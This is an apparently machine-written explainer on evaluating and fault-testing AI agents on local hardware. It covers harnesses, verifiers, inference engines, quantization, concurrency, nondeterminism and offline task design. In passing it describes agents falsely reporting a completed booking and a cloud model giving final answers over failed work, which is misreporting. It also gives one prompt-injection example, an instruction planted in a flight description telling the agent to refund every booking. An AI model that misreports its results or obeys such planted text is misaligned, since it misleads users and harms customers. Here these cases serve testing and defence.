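# Benchmarking and Fault-Testing AI Agents on a Local Machine

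## What it means to evaluate an agent locally

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, requesting an action from other software, reading the result, and requesting another until it stops. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks whose correct outcome the tester knows, then measuring how often it reaches that outcome, how long it takes, what it costs, and how it performs when something it depends on fails. Several companies sell this as a hosted service, where customers send their agent's records to be stored and graded. Local evaluation runs on hardware the tester controls, such as a laptop, a workstation with a good graphics card, or a company's own server.

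*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. An agent also has side effects, so its mistakes can do more than produce bad text. If it handles a booking badly, it has changed somebody's booking.

### One run, from instruction to grade

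Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday morning if the change costs less than 50 euros. The agent stack, the ordinary code around the model, sends the model this request and a list of available functions for looking up a booking, searching for flights, and changing a booking. The model can only output text and cannot run the functions itself, so it outputs a tool call, a structured request that here names the look-up function and supplies the booking reference. The stack runs the function, appends the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

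The model's second reply is a call to the search function, which returns two departures, one at 09:10 for 35 euros extra and one at 11:40 for 80. The model then writes to the customer and offers the earlier flight. The customer agrees, the model calls the change function, and the booking system returns a confirmation. The model then writes a final answer that contains no tool call, which ends the loop. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025), a small study of what happens when an agent's tools fail, describes the same cycle of model call, tool run and returned observation.

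An evaluation harness is the program that starts tasks, runs the agent and records what happens. For a test, it fills a throwaway database with invented bookings. A script or a second language model, called the simulated user, plays the customer. The harness saves the trajectory, which is the ordered record of every message, tool call and tool result. A person, a verifier or a judge then grades the run. A verifier is a program that checks the outcome directly. In this example, it checks that the booking now shows Saturday at 09:10, that there is one charge of 35 euros, and that no other booking has changed. A judge is a language model that reads the answer or the whole trajectory and scores what a program can't easily check, such as whether the agent mentioned the charge before making it.

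The verifier checks the database because the agent's final message is poor evidence that the task was completed. An agent can write "Your flight is now on Saturday" whether or not it changed the booking. Mohammadi and colleagues accordingly describe task completion as reaching a desired state or meeting the task's specific criteria.

### What a hosted evaluation service does

LangChain's LangSmith is a typical hosted service with unusually detailed documentation. According to LangChain's *Evaluation concepts*, a user builds a dataset of examples, each with an input and, optionally, a reference output. For each run, LangSmith stores the inputs, the outputs and the intermediate steps, including every tool call and model call. Evaluators then score the run. They can be code checks, language-model judges, human reviewers working through a queue, or side-by-side comparisons of two runs. LangSmith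 groups the outputs, scores and traces (its word for recorded trajectories) from one version of an agent into an "experiment" and displays it next to the experiments for other versions. For the airline agent, LangSmith would store the customer's request, the booking record, both fares and the judge's comments.

How long LangChain keeps traces depends on their tier. New traces normally get the base tier, which lasted 14 days as of March 2026, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*. The extended tier lasted 400 days at that time, but LangChain's *Usage and billing* sets a maximum of 180 days for new traces on the company's cloud from September 14, 2026. Runs that belong to an experiment start in the extended tier by default, so test data typically stays longer than everyday traffic. Datasets don't expire. After a trace expires, LangChain deletes its inputs and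 outputs but may keep some metadata indefinitely for analytics and billing.

Customers can also delete data themselves. By default, deleting a dataset example affects only the current version of the dataset and preserves the history. LangChain offers a separate "hard delete" that removes the contents from every version. A service has to keep last month's runs to compare last month's agent with this month's. But a tester with confidential bookings in the test set needs to know these rules before the first upload, since changes to the retention setting apply only to new traces.

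### Degrees of local

"Local" rarely describes a whole setup. The model under test, the tools, the simulated user, the judge and the logs can each be on the tester's machine or elsewhere, and product names are a poor guide to which. BrowserStack's *Local Experiment Runs* execute the test on the user's machine, then upload the scores and traces to BrowserStack's platform. In LangSmith, by contrast, users can turn off result uploading so that LangChain records nothing, but the agent and its evaluators run exactly as before, including any calls the evaluators make to remote models.

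The table gives some common arrangements. It assumes that the judge reads only the request and the final answer unless the row states otherwise.

| Arrangement | Model | Tools | Simulated user | Judge | Logs | What leaves the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully local | local | local | local | local | local | nothing |
| Cloud judge | local | local | local | remote | local | every request and answer |
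| Hosted results | local | local | local | local | remote | full trajectories and scores |
| Hosted model | remote | local | local | local | local | the whole conversation, at every step |
| Hosted service | remote | local | remote | remote | remote | nearly everything, to several companies |

The cloud-judge row is the easiest to miss. A study can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) on its own hardware and be described as local, yet still send every answer to a cloud provider for grading. This happens with MCP-Injector, a fault-injection tool. If the judge needs the full trajectory, the provider also receives the tool results.

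A remote model exposes more data than people tend to expect, because the stack resends the conversation each time round the loop. The airline's database may stay on the local machine, but every record the agent looks up is sent to the model's provider. Iannillo's setup is partly local in this way, with a thin Python wrapper that breaks the tools and models hosted by OpenAI. Flakestorm's *How It Works*, a vendor's page for a tool that stress-tests agents, counts both running models on one's own machine and using one's own paid keys for Gemini, Claude or OpenAI as local execution. The two differ greatly in confidentiality, because using a paid key sends the agent's data to an outside company.

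### Reasons to stay local, and what it costs

Confidential data is the strongest reason to evaluate locally. Mohammadi and colleagues list secure data access and compliance among the company needs that existing agent research rarely addresses. A realistic test of the airline agent requires realistic bookings, which a company may have no right to send to an outside grader. A related reason is that some networks have no outside connection. Langfuse, a competitor of LangSmith, can be self-hosted on these "air-gapped" networks.

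Local evaluation saves money mainly on model usage, because the evaluation service costs relatively little. Langfuse, a competitor of LangSmith, lists LangSmith's rates at half a cent per base trace plus a quarter of a cent for extended retention, though the exact figures deserve a check. At those rates, 10,000 test runs with one trace each would cost about 75 dollars before seat fees and any free allowance. Model providers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Because the stack resends the conversation at each step, input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and a run takes 20 steps, the conversation ends up 20,000 tokens long, but the stack has sent 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens to the model, before any discount for repeated text. Over hundreds of tasks, run with and without faults, owning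 the hardware starts to look reasonable, although the tester then has to pay for electricity and wait for the runs to finish.

Then there is control over versions. A provider can update or retire a hosted model, whereas a downloaded file of weights stays as it was, and a tester can rerun last year's experiment on last year's model. (The program that runs the model also has to stay the same.)

However, models that fit on a desktop machine are mostly smaller than the ones companies deploy, and resilience measured on one may not carry over to the other. In Iannillo's experiment, with faults injected throughout, the smallest of three OpenAI models gave a correct final answer in 54.7% of runs and the best in 78.7%. The models also differed in training, and the five tasks were very easy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, the gap is a reason to be wary of testing a small local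 model as a stand-in for a large hosted one.

Local testers also do their own maintenance, and testing locally doesn't guarantee privacy. Under LangChain's instructions for self-hosted LangSmith, a customer who keeps trace data in bulk file storage and chooses a custom 90-day retention period must also add a matching clean-up rule to that storage, or the files will stay there. A poorly maintained local server can therefore hold confidential trajectories longer than the cloud service would have.

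Finally, outsiders cannot check results from private tasks and logs. A reader who sees "our agent succeeds 85% of the time" cannot tell how hard the tasks were. Private tasks do, however, have the advantage that no model can have seen the answers in its training data.

### Faults, failures and attacks

Much of local agent testing consists of breaking something on purpose, and the vocabulary for that comes from the older field of dependable computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech runs together. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

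Suppose the airline's search function returns a fare of 35 euros when the true fare is 85. From the agent's side, the wrong fare is a fault. Once it is in the conversation, the agent's state contains an error, but there is no failure yet. If the change function reports the true price before charging and the model goes back to the customer, the error is corrected without harm. If the agent changes the booking and the customer pays 85 euros, that is a failure. The labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system, because for the people who maintain the search function, the wrong fare was a failure from the start.

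Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and dormant faults are common in agent tests. Iannillo made a tool hang forever in 45 runs, and 15 of them still ended with the correct answer. In all 15, the model had worked out the answer by itself without ever calling the broken tool, so these runs should not be counted as recoveries. Failures also differ in whether the agent reports them. If an agent reports that it could not change a flight booking, the customer knows to telephone the airline. Avižienis and colleagues call this a signaled failure. A false confirmation is an unsignaled failure, and the customer doesn't learn about it until they reach the airport.

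Avižienis and colleagues class a fault as malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm, and nonmalicious otherwise. An altered tool result could be either. A list of flights might be truncated by accident, or someone might add an instruction to a flight description telling the agent to refund every booking. The latter is a prompt injection, text planted in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. A tester can sample accidental faults at roughly the rate they occur, but an attacker picks whichever input works best and tries again, so an average over random faults is a bad estimate of safety against attacks. Flakestorm groups hidden instructions in tool results with timeouts and rate limits under "environment chaos", and also offers a single overall score. That score can rise because the agent got better at retrying, even if it is still just as easy to hijack.

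### From fault injection to chaos engineering

Fault injection means deliberately causing a chosen fault to observe the response. Engineers adopted it because dependable computers may run for years between failures, which is too long to wait. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) reports injecting physical faults into prototypes to test whether their protective mechanisms worked. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes one laboratory's rig, in which a processor sat under a radiation source in a vacuum chamber while a second, unexposed processor supplied the correct values for comparison. It also describes the cheaper method of injecting faults through software. The parts of its general setup carry over to agents with little change: a workload, a library of faults, an injector, a monitor, and something to collect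 and analyze the data.

Hsueh and colleagues note that software injection can't reach every location and may disturb the system it is supposed to observe. More importantly, they note that injection covers only emulated faults and doesn't measure mean time between failures. If an agent survives 90% of injected timeouts, its failures per month still depend on how often real timeouts happen, which has to be measured in real use.

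Chaos engineering applies the idea to large internet services. It grew out of Chaos Monkey, a Netflix program that picks virtual servers at random and shuts them down, during working hours so that engineers are there to respond. Netflix had announced the program's release by July 2012, the date of a blog post in the references of *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017). Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned the practice into an experiment with four steps, which *Principles of Chaos Engineering* repeats:

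1. Choose a measurable output that indicates normal behavior, the "steady state".
2. Hypothesize that it will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a realistic fault in the experimental group.
4. Look for a difference between the groups.

Netflix's steady state was the number of viewers who start a video each second. In an example from Basiri and colleagues, requests to the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching fail for a small group of users and succeed for a control group. If both groups start videos at about the same rate, viewers can evidently manage without that service. The hypothesis is about video starts, which are measured at the boundary of the system, where failures affect users. Engineers also watch processor load and response times, but these aren't part of the hypothesis.

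On a single machine, the two groups can take turns. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) uses a control phase followed by an experimental phase to test how Java programs handle exceptions. For the airline agent, a tester could run the rebooking task 50 times undisturbed, record how often the verifier passes the final booking, then run it 50 more times with the first flight search timing out. A success rate from 50 runs is much noisier than Netflix's measure, which pools a huge number of viewers and moves predictably over the day. If the true rate is 80% in both phases, a gap of eight percentage points could easily arise by chance.

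Local testing also rules out experiments in production, which Basiri and colleagues thought essential. They want to test on real traffic even where a full copy of the system exists, because synthetic clients never behave quite like real ones. That objection applies to a simulated airline customer. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance written for agents, instead recommends injecting faults outside production and writing down beforehand which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take. For an agent that can charge a customer's card, AWS's advice seems the better default. Without live traffic, the local tester needs another source for the list of faults, and records of past outages, which Basiri and colleagues also recommend, are the obvious place to start.

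## How the local model server changes the result

A fault test compares an agent's results with and without the fault, so the tester first needs a baseline. On a local machine, that baseline depends on both the model and the program that serves it. Two people can run the same agent on the same tasks with the same weights and get very different scores because they serve the model differently.

The inference engine is the program that serves the model. Common free ones are llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang. When the airline agent's stack sends a conversation to the engine, the engine first applies the chat template, a model-specific format that turns the messages and the list of tools into one long text. It then splits the text into tokens, runs the model on them, and picks output tokens one at a time until the model signals the end of its reply or the reply reaches its length limit. A tool-call parser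 then converts any tool call in the output into the structured request that the stack expects. Each of these steps can go wrong or differ between engines, even when the model's weights are the same.

### Chat templates and tool-call parsers

Suppose the airline model writes a correct call to the change function, but in a format the parser doesn't recognize. The stack receives plain text instead of a tool call, treats it as the final answer, and ends the loop. The verifier finds the flight still on Friday and records a failure, just as it would if the model had chosen the wrong flight.

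Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that problems like this can outweigh the effect a study sets out to measure. They mainly studied how an agent's recovery depends on where in the conversation a tool error appears, but they also ran the same benchmarks on four engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, SGLang and GeulPU, which Woo wrote. A proxy in front of the engines set the temperature to 0 and kept the template options the same, and each model had the same context size and concurrency on every engine.

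Each task in the ToolMaze benchmark has one point where a tool can fail. In the runs where nothing failed, Llama-3.3-70B passed 12 of 50 tasks (24%) on llama.cpp and 41 (82%) on GeulPU. Both engines ran the model in the same 4-bit format, so weight precision doesn't explain the gap. Woo and colleagues attribute it to differences between the engines but don't trace it to a particular defect.

Another gap was traced mostly to how the engines parse tool calls and check requests. Loud/Quiet is a set of 24 multi-turn tasks, scored from 0 to 1 by how well the final state matches a reference. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.34 and 0.41 on the three established engines and between 0.81 and 0.85 on GeulPU. llama.cpp couldn't parse the model's tool calls and returned server errors, 34 times in 85 requests during a pilot. vLLM and SGLang rejected any conversation history with several tool calls in one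 turn. These errors ended between 120 and 137 runs on each of the three engines, all with this model. The llama.cpp score alone would suggest that Llama-3.1-8B is bad at multi-turn tasks.

The engines didn't all run identical weights. For the smaller models, GeulPU and llama.cpp used 8-bit files, while vLLM and SGLang used the original 16-bit weights. For Qwen3-32B, the two pairs used different 8-bit formats. Precision can't explain a rejected request, but it makes the smaller differences between engines hard to interpret. Some engines also produced similar results, with GeulPU (recovery feature off) coming within a point of both vLLM and SGLang over all the small-model ToolMaze runs.

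GeulPU's maker ran this comparison, so it deserves some suspicion, although Woo and colleagues also report GeulPU's defects in detail. The template for Qwen2.5-7B showed the model an example tool call with doubled braces, and the model copied them. llama.cpp could still parse these calls, but GeulPU parsed none of the model's calls in 1,734 replies until the team fixed the problem. Another bug came from the test folders, whose names contained Korean characters on GeulPU only. When Qwen3-32B had to write one of these characters in a file path, its most likely next token was a special marker that belongs at the start of a message. GeulPU emitted the marker, which broke the call, and the agent treated the fragment as its final answer. llama.cpp restricts tool calls with a grammar, so it produced a well-formed call with the character missing. The problem went away with plain folder names.

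Engines can also render the same conversation differently. When all four received the same opening request, SGLang's rendered text was longer than the others' by 364 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B and by 280 with Qwen3-32B. One model was excluded from the study partly because the template in its weight file did not support tools. Saving and reading the rendered text of one request can show whether the list of tools is missing or garbled.

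The template often controls whether the model reasons at length before answering. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 1,952 requests that called for one of 157 biomedical tools, or for none. Switching reasoning on raised the share of fully correct responses for five of the models and lowered it for four. It also raised the average output from 123–340 tokens per request to 417–952, depending on the model. A results table that lists "Qwen3.5-27B" without the reasoning setting therefore doesn't fully describe what was tested.

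### Quantization

A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for any ordinary graphics card, but only about 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Most local testers therefore use quantized weights. Scores on standard benchmarks usually drop by only a point or two at 4 bits, but those benchmarks mostly test single answers, while an agent has to get a series of tool calls right.

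In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests through tool calls and conversation with a simulated user, and kept the simulated user at full precision throughout. Four models ran on both retail and telecom tasks, and two on telecom only. Each combination of model, precision and domain had 114 tasks, with four attempts at each.

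The final score did not change significantly between 16 and 4 bits in any of the ten combinations of model and domain. But when Jang and colleagues counted individual tool calls, they found that Gemma-4-31B, on telecom tasks, named tools that were not on its list much more often at 4 bits. The number of such calls rose from 649 to 1,646, or from 19.5% to 38.3% of its calls, while its final score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%.

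The damage barely showed in the original scores because the benchmark allows an agent up to ten failed calls before ending the attempt. Gemma usually got an error message, tried something else and finished the task. Jang and colleagues then rescored the same runs, counting a success only if the agent had made at most two failed calls. The gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

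Almost all the wrong tool names at 4 bits were ones the model had already produced at 16 bits. Jang and colleagues suggest that the small errors from quantization flip only close decisions, so they mainly affect a model that was already prone to a mistake. Qwen-3.6-27B almost never called a nonexistent tool at 16 bits (0.38% of calls) and didn't get noticeably worse at 4 bits (0.47%). A second Gemma model was already prone to the mistake, but its increase from 19.3% at 16 bits to 23.1% at 4 bits was not statistically significant. At 8 bits, no model's score fell significantly.

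In fault testing, injected faults and the model's own bad calls may count toward the same error limit. If a 4-bit agent uses up half the limit calling nonexistent tools, it can tolerate fewer timeouts from the flight search before the run fails. The tester could easily mistake that failure for poor handling of timeouts.

Other measurements also find that quantization barely changes final scores but can change how an agent reaches its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested quantized coding agents on 115 programming problems, with three attempts at each, and found no significant accuracy gap after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, a small Qwen model (7B) needed more steps on some problems. It solved eight problems in one shot at 16 bits but needed the tool loop to solve the same eight under AWQ, a common 4-bit method. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*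 (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% at 16 bits and 80.0% at 4 bits, where it fits in roughly 6.5 GB. Across three sizes of the same model family, the difference changed sign and was never distinguishable from chance.

Quantization's effect on recovery from tool failures is less predictable. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models under five prompts. The 8-bit Llama model scored between 0 and 20.2 points higher than the 4-bit version on matched tasks. For Qwen, the 4-bit version led by 50 points under one prompt, and the 8-bit version led by 35 under another. Part of the Llama result depended on a lenient tool that accepted an arithmetic expression where it should have required a number. Rescoring the same logs under a stricter rule reversed that part of the result. I wouldn't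 trust a general rule about quantization and resilience yet, and a tester who plans to deploy a 4-bit model should test the 4-bit version.

### Context limits, concurrency and timeouts

Running several tasks at once saves a lot of time, but it can also ruin the results. *AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by running 60 tasks from three existing benchmarks on two machines. The tasks had fixed inputs and outcomes a program could check, and ranged from adding up food sales in a spreadsheet to recovering a password from a deleted file. One machine was a workstation with an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The other was a compact computer with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, set to give its graphics processor 96 GB of memory.

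Han and colleagues tried four deployment architectures. The local-only agent used a model on the machine, and the cloud-only agent used a remote one. In the cloud-led hybrid, the cloud model directed the task and delegated steps to the local model. In the local-led hybrid, the local model did the work and consulted the cloud model when it needed help. Tools always ran locally. They limited the number of simultaneous tasks to one, two, four or eight, for a total of 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 configurations and 1,920 runs. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 60.

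| Architecture | RTX 5090, one at a time | RTX 5090, eight at a time | Max+ 395, one at a time | Max+ 395, eight at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 35 | 12 | 31 | 22 |
| Cloud-only | 50 | 48 | 47 | 51 |
| Cloud-led hybrid | 39 | 6 | 39 | below 22 |
| Local-led hybrid | 44 | 7 | 44 | just above 22 |

The collapse on the RTX 5090 comes from how the engine stores conversations. The engine keeps intermediate results for every token it has processed in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the conversation again for each new word. The cache takes up graphics memory, and all concurrent requests shared one pool. Each agent had a context window of 65,536 tokens on both machines. On the AMD machine, the pool held 524,288 tokens, enough for eight full windows. On the RTX 5090, it held 65,536, an average of about 8,000 for each of eight agents, so a request could run out of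 room while far below its own limit.

When running eight tasks at a time on the RTX 5090, the local-only agent failed 48 tasks. The causes included 32 context-limit errors and 11 execution errors. The AMD machine had no context-limit errors, but it was slower, and 20 local-only tasks exceeded the two-hour time limit. The hybrids timed out more often, with 41 timeouts for the cloud-led agent and 33 for the local-led one.

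Failure labels can also be misleading, as the cloud-led hybrid shows. On the RTX 5090 with eight tasks at a time, it recorded 44 wrong final results and no context-limit errors. But in all 44 cases, the local model had hit a context error and the cloud model then gave a final answer anyway. In ten more tasks, the cloud model delegated work to the broken local agent over 100 times per task until time ran out. It typically received only a generic failure report.

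Running eight tasks at a time instead of one cut the local-only suite from 16.7 hours to 2.6 on the RTX 5090 and, despite the failures, raised the number of successful tasks per hour from 2.1 to 4.6. But a fault test run that way would mostly measure the effects of the shared cache. Han and colleagues recommend running one task at a time where reliable completion matters. A tester could also try a smaller context window or a more compact cache, then check for context errors before continuing.

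The local agent had 35 successes and the cloud agent had 50, but they used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to location alone. The local model was Qwen3.8-27B at 6 bits, with at most 8,192 output tokens per call. The cloud model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a window of a million tokens and up to 384,000 output tokens. The comparison is between two deployments that someone might choose. The gap varied by type of task. On the RTX 5090, the local agent matched the cloud agent on calculation problems, with each solving 5 of 8, but it solved only 4 of 12 difficult terminal tasks, while the cloud agent solved 11.

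Han and colleagues ran each architecture three times on the RTX 5090, at both the lowest and highest concurrency. Success counts varied between runs by up to 6 of the 60 tasks. The local-only agent completed 35, 35 and 41 tasks when running one at a time, and 12, 12 and 11 when running eight at a time, a drop far larger than the variation between runs. With one task at a time, the cloud-led hybrid's small advantage over local-only did not hold across runs. It led 39 to 35 in the first run and trailed 39 to 41 in the third.

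AgBench also measures the privacy trade-off. Of 527 sensitive items in the task files, such as credentials and personal records, the cloud-only agent sent 76% to the cloud model and the local-only agent sent none. When tasks ran one at a time, the local-led hybrid sent 22% on the RTX 5090 and 13% on the AMD machine. Its cloud model charges for the whole suite were higher than the cloud-only agent's on the RTX 5090 (about 80 cents against 68) but lower on the AMD machine (about 67 cents against 76).

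The output limit can cause failures even with a single task running. Woo and colleagues also tested Qwen Code, a coding agent that requests up to 32,000 output tokens. With a 32,768-token context window, that leaves 768 tokens for the prompt. SGLang rejected every request, while the other engines reduced the limit and processed the requests. The team reran SGLang with an 8,192-token limit, but the test was not quite equivalent because some answers on the other engines had exceeded that length.

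### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the engine always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a seed makes the random draws repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls only sampling, and that numerical effects need separate treatment. Because of these effects, a model at temperature 0 can still give different answers to the same question.

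Changes in the result start with rounding. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one can lose some or all of the small one. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of eight numbers that produce 102 different totals depending on the order in which they are added.

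Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's output varies mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that an engine processes together, and not, as usually explained, because a graphics processor's parallel cores add numbers in whatever order they finish. The same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts afterwards. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, and so the rounding. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there.

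The lab tested this by sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0. Standard vLLM produced 80 different completions, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum. With "batch-invariant" software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the differing completions had matched for their first 102 tokens. That article names a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but another source names the 8-billion one. In a chat, the divergence may only change a phrase, but in an agent it might change whether the agent picks the 09:10 flight or whether it searches again.

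Nobody else uses a local tester's server, but running several tasks at once varies the batch size just as other users' requests would. Running one task at a time removes this cause of variation, but prefix caching is another. An agent's stack resends the conversation at every step, and prefix caching saves work by reusing the engine's results for the part it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change the answer even when every request runs alone, because it changes how many tokens the engine processes in one pass. Quantization made the divergence worse. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the inference software changed, with prefix caching among the causes.

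Model servers can produce deterministic output, but at lower throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a throughput loss of about 61.5% for the original batch-invariant software and about 34% for a later version in SGLang. According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, SGLang's published speed tests had prefix caching switched off, so an agent that normally benefits from caching may slow down by a different amount. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could slow everything else in its batch, cutting throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, then verifying it and regenerating the parts that fail. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work to fixed sizes, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

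These drawbacks matter most to companies with many users. Someone running a test overnight can often accept them, and exact repetition is very useful for finding out which fault changed a run. Woo and colleagues reran 666 conversations in GeulPU's deterministic mode and reproduced every token. However, repeating an identical run adds no new evidence about how often the agent succeeds. Most testers will use an ordinary engine and have to measure the variation between runs. When Jang and colleagues repeated a set of 456 attempts on vLLM, the average score changed by about 1.5 points.

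### Settings to fix and record before injecting faults

Tzanis and Klontzas give a good example of a usable record. They name the llama.cpp build (b11929), the seed, the output limit of 16,384 tokens, the parser (llama.cpp's own) and the graphics card. They also say which model had no way to turn reasoning off and what they used instead. The record for an agent that runs for many steps needs a few more entries, because the agent's conversation grows and it can run into timeouts.

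| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | the exact file and its quantization format |
| Engine | name, build, graphics card and driver software |
| Chat template | the template itself, the reasoning setting, and the rendered text of one request |
| Tool-call parser | its name and version, and whether a grammar restricts the calls |
| Context | the window for each request, the size and precision of the shared cache, and what the stack does when the window is full |
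| Output limit | tokens per reply, and whether the engine shortens or rejects a request that asks for too many |
| Decoding | temperature, seed, and any method for drafting several tokens at once |
| Load | tasks and model requests running at the same time, prefix caching, and any deterministic mode |
| Time and error limits | timeouts for each model request, tool call and task, automatic retries, and the number of failed calls allowed |

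With these settings held constant, the tester runs every task without injected faults and counts parsing failures, rejected requests, context errors and timeouts separately from wrong answers. If one in ten of the airline agent's runs already fails because the cache is full, the tester should fix that first. Otherwise some of the runs with an injected timeout will fail because of the cache, and the tester won't be able to tell which ones from the score alone. The tester also has to keep the load the same in the runs with and without injected faults, since an agent that waits or retries changes how many requests reach the server at once.

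## Tasks, isolation and grading on one machine

An agent task has four parts: an instruction, an initial state, a set of tools, and a verifier that decides success. A chatbot test can consist of just a question and an answer, but an agent changes records and files, so the test has to supply them and inspect them afterwards. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) converted seven existing agent benchmarks to a similar format of instruction, tools and environment, and kept each benchmark's own rule for success.

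### An offline task and its success check

Suppose Maya asks a calendar assistant: "Move Thursday's budget review with Priya to the earliest time on Friday when we're both free, and let her know." The initial state is a small database in a single file and a clock fixed at Monday, October 12, 2026, so that "Friday" means the same date in every run. The budget review is meeting 12 and lasts an hour. The working day starts at 9:00. On Friday, Maya is busy from 9:00 to 10:00 and again from 14:00, and Priya is busy from 10:00 to 11:30, so the right answer is 11:30. An agent that looks only at Maya's calendar will pick 10:00.

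The agent gets three tools: `list_meetings`, `move_meeting` and `send_message`. All three work on the same database, and sent messages go into a table instead of to a mail server. The harness copies the database before and after the run and gives both copies to the verifier, which can be very short:

```python
def passed(before, after):
    expected = dict(before.meetings)
    expected[12] = {**expected[12],
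                    "start": "2026-10-16 11:30",
                    "end":   "2026-10-16 12:30"}
    new = after.messages[len(before.messages):]
    return after.meetings == expected and [m.to for m in new] == ["priya"]
```

The function builds the expected meeting table, with a new time for meeting 12 and every other record unchanged, and compares it with the real table. It also requires exactly one new message, addressed to Priya. Comparing the whole table catches an agent that moves Priya's other meeting to free up 10:00. The function doesn't check the message's text. A search for "11:30" would reject "half past eleven", so checking the text may need a model judge or a person.

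Verifiers have bugs too, and private tasks have few outside readers to find them. Before testing an agent, the tester should run the verifier on cases with known grades. A scripted solution must pass, while a run that changes nothing and a near miss such as 10:00 must both fail. A legitimate solution that takes another route is also worth trying. If an agent messages Priya once to say it is looking for a new time and again to confirm it, this function fails the run because it requires exactly one message. Whether that is fair depends on how much an extra message matters, and the tester should decide this before seeing any results.

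Zhu and colleagues replay a reference solution from the agent's starting state, then compare the resulting end state with the agent's. This avoids writing out the expected tables by hand, but a task with several acceptable end states needs several reference solutions.

A model's score on the same task can still change with the agent stack. Zhu and colleagues ran the seven benchmarks through one shared stack and compared the results with the published scores. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%, which reversed their order. The trajectories suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short calls that ran directly, while GPT-4o's wordier output delayed its calls or broke the format. On Agent-SafetyBench, the share of Llama-3.1-70B's interactions that the scorer rated safe fell from 31.2% to 21.0%, apparently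 because fewer calls failed to parse and so more unsafe actions ran.

### Stand-ins for remote services

Agents that handle email, payments or web searches normally call external services, so a local test needs substitutes for them.

The calendar tools above are a stateful mock, a small program that imitates the service and remembers changes. If the agent moves the meeting and lists the calendar again, it sees the new time. A mock can handle any call its author chose to support, but it lacks the rest of the real service, such as permission rules, rate limits, confusing error messages and badly ranked search results, so scores on mocks may be too high. A mock should reject the calls that the real service would reject, because a permissive mock can change a comparison, as in the quantization study where a tool accepted an arithmetic expression instead of a number.

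Another option is to record the real service's replies once and serve them from a file. Tzanis and Klontzas did this for the decision models in their study, which choose from a list of options without writing text. They stored each answer under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model, the question and its options. Replaying the stored answers rebuilt all 12,756 records because the replay used exactly the same questions, but a live agent often makes requests that weren't recorded. If the recording covers only Priya's Friday meetings and the agent asks for her whole week, the file has no matching entry.

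When an agent makes a call that was never recorded, the harness can return an error, but that penalizes the agent for taking a route nobody took during recording. It can return the closest match, which may contain the wrong data, such as another day's meetings. It can also forward the call to the real service, which means the test is no longer offline. The safest choice is probably to stop the run, label it a recording miss, and report how many runs ended that way. Misses are likely to be more common in runs with injected faults, because an agent whose usual call fails will try unusual ones. If the number of misses differs greatly between runs with and without faults, comparing them is useless.

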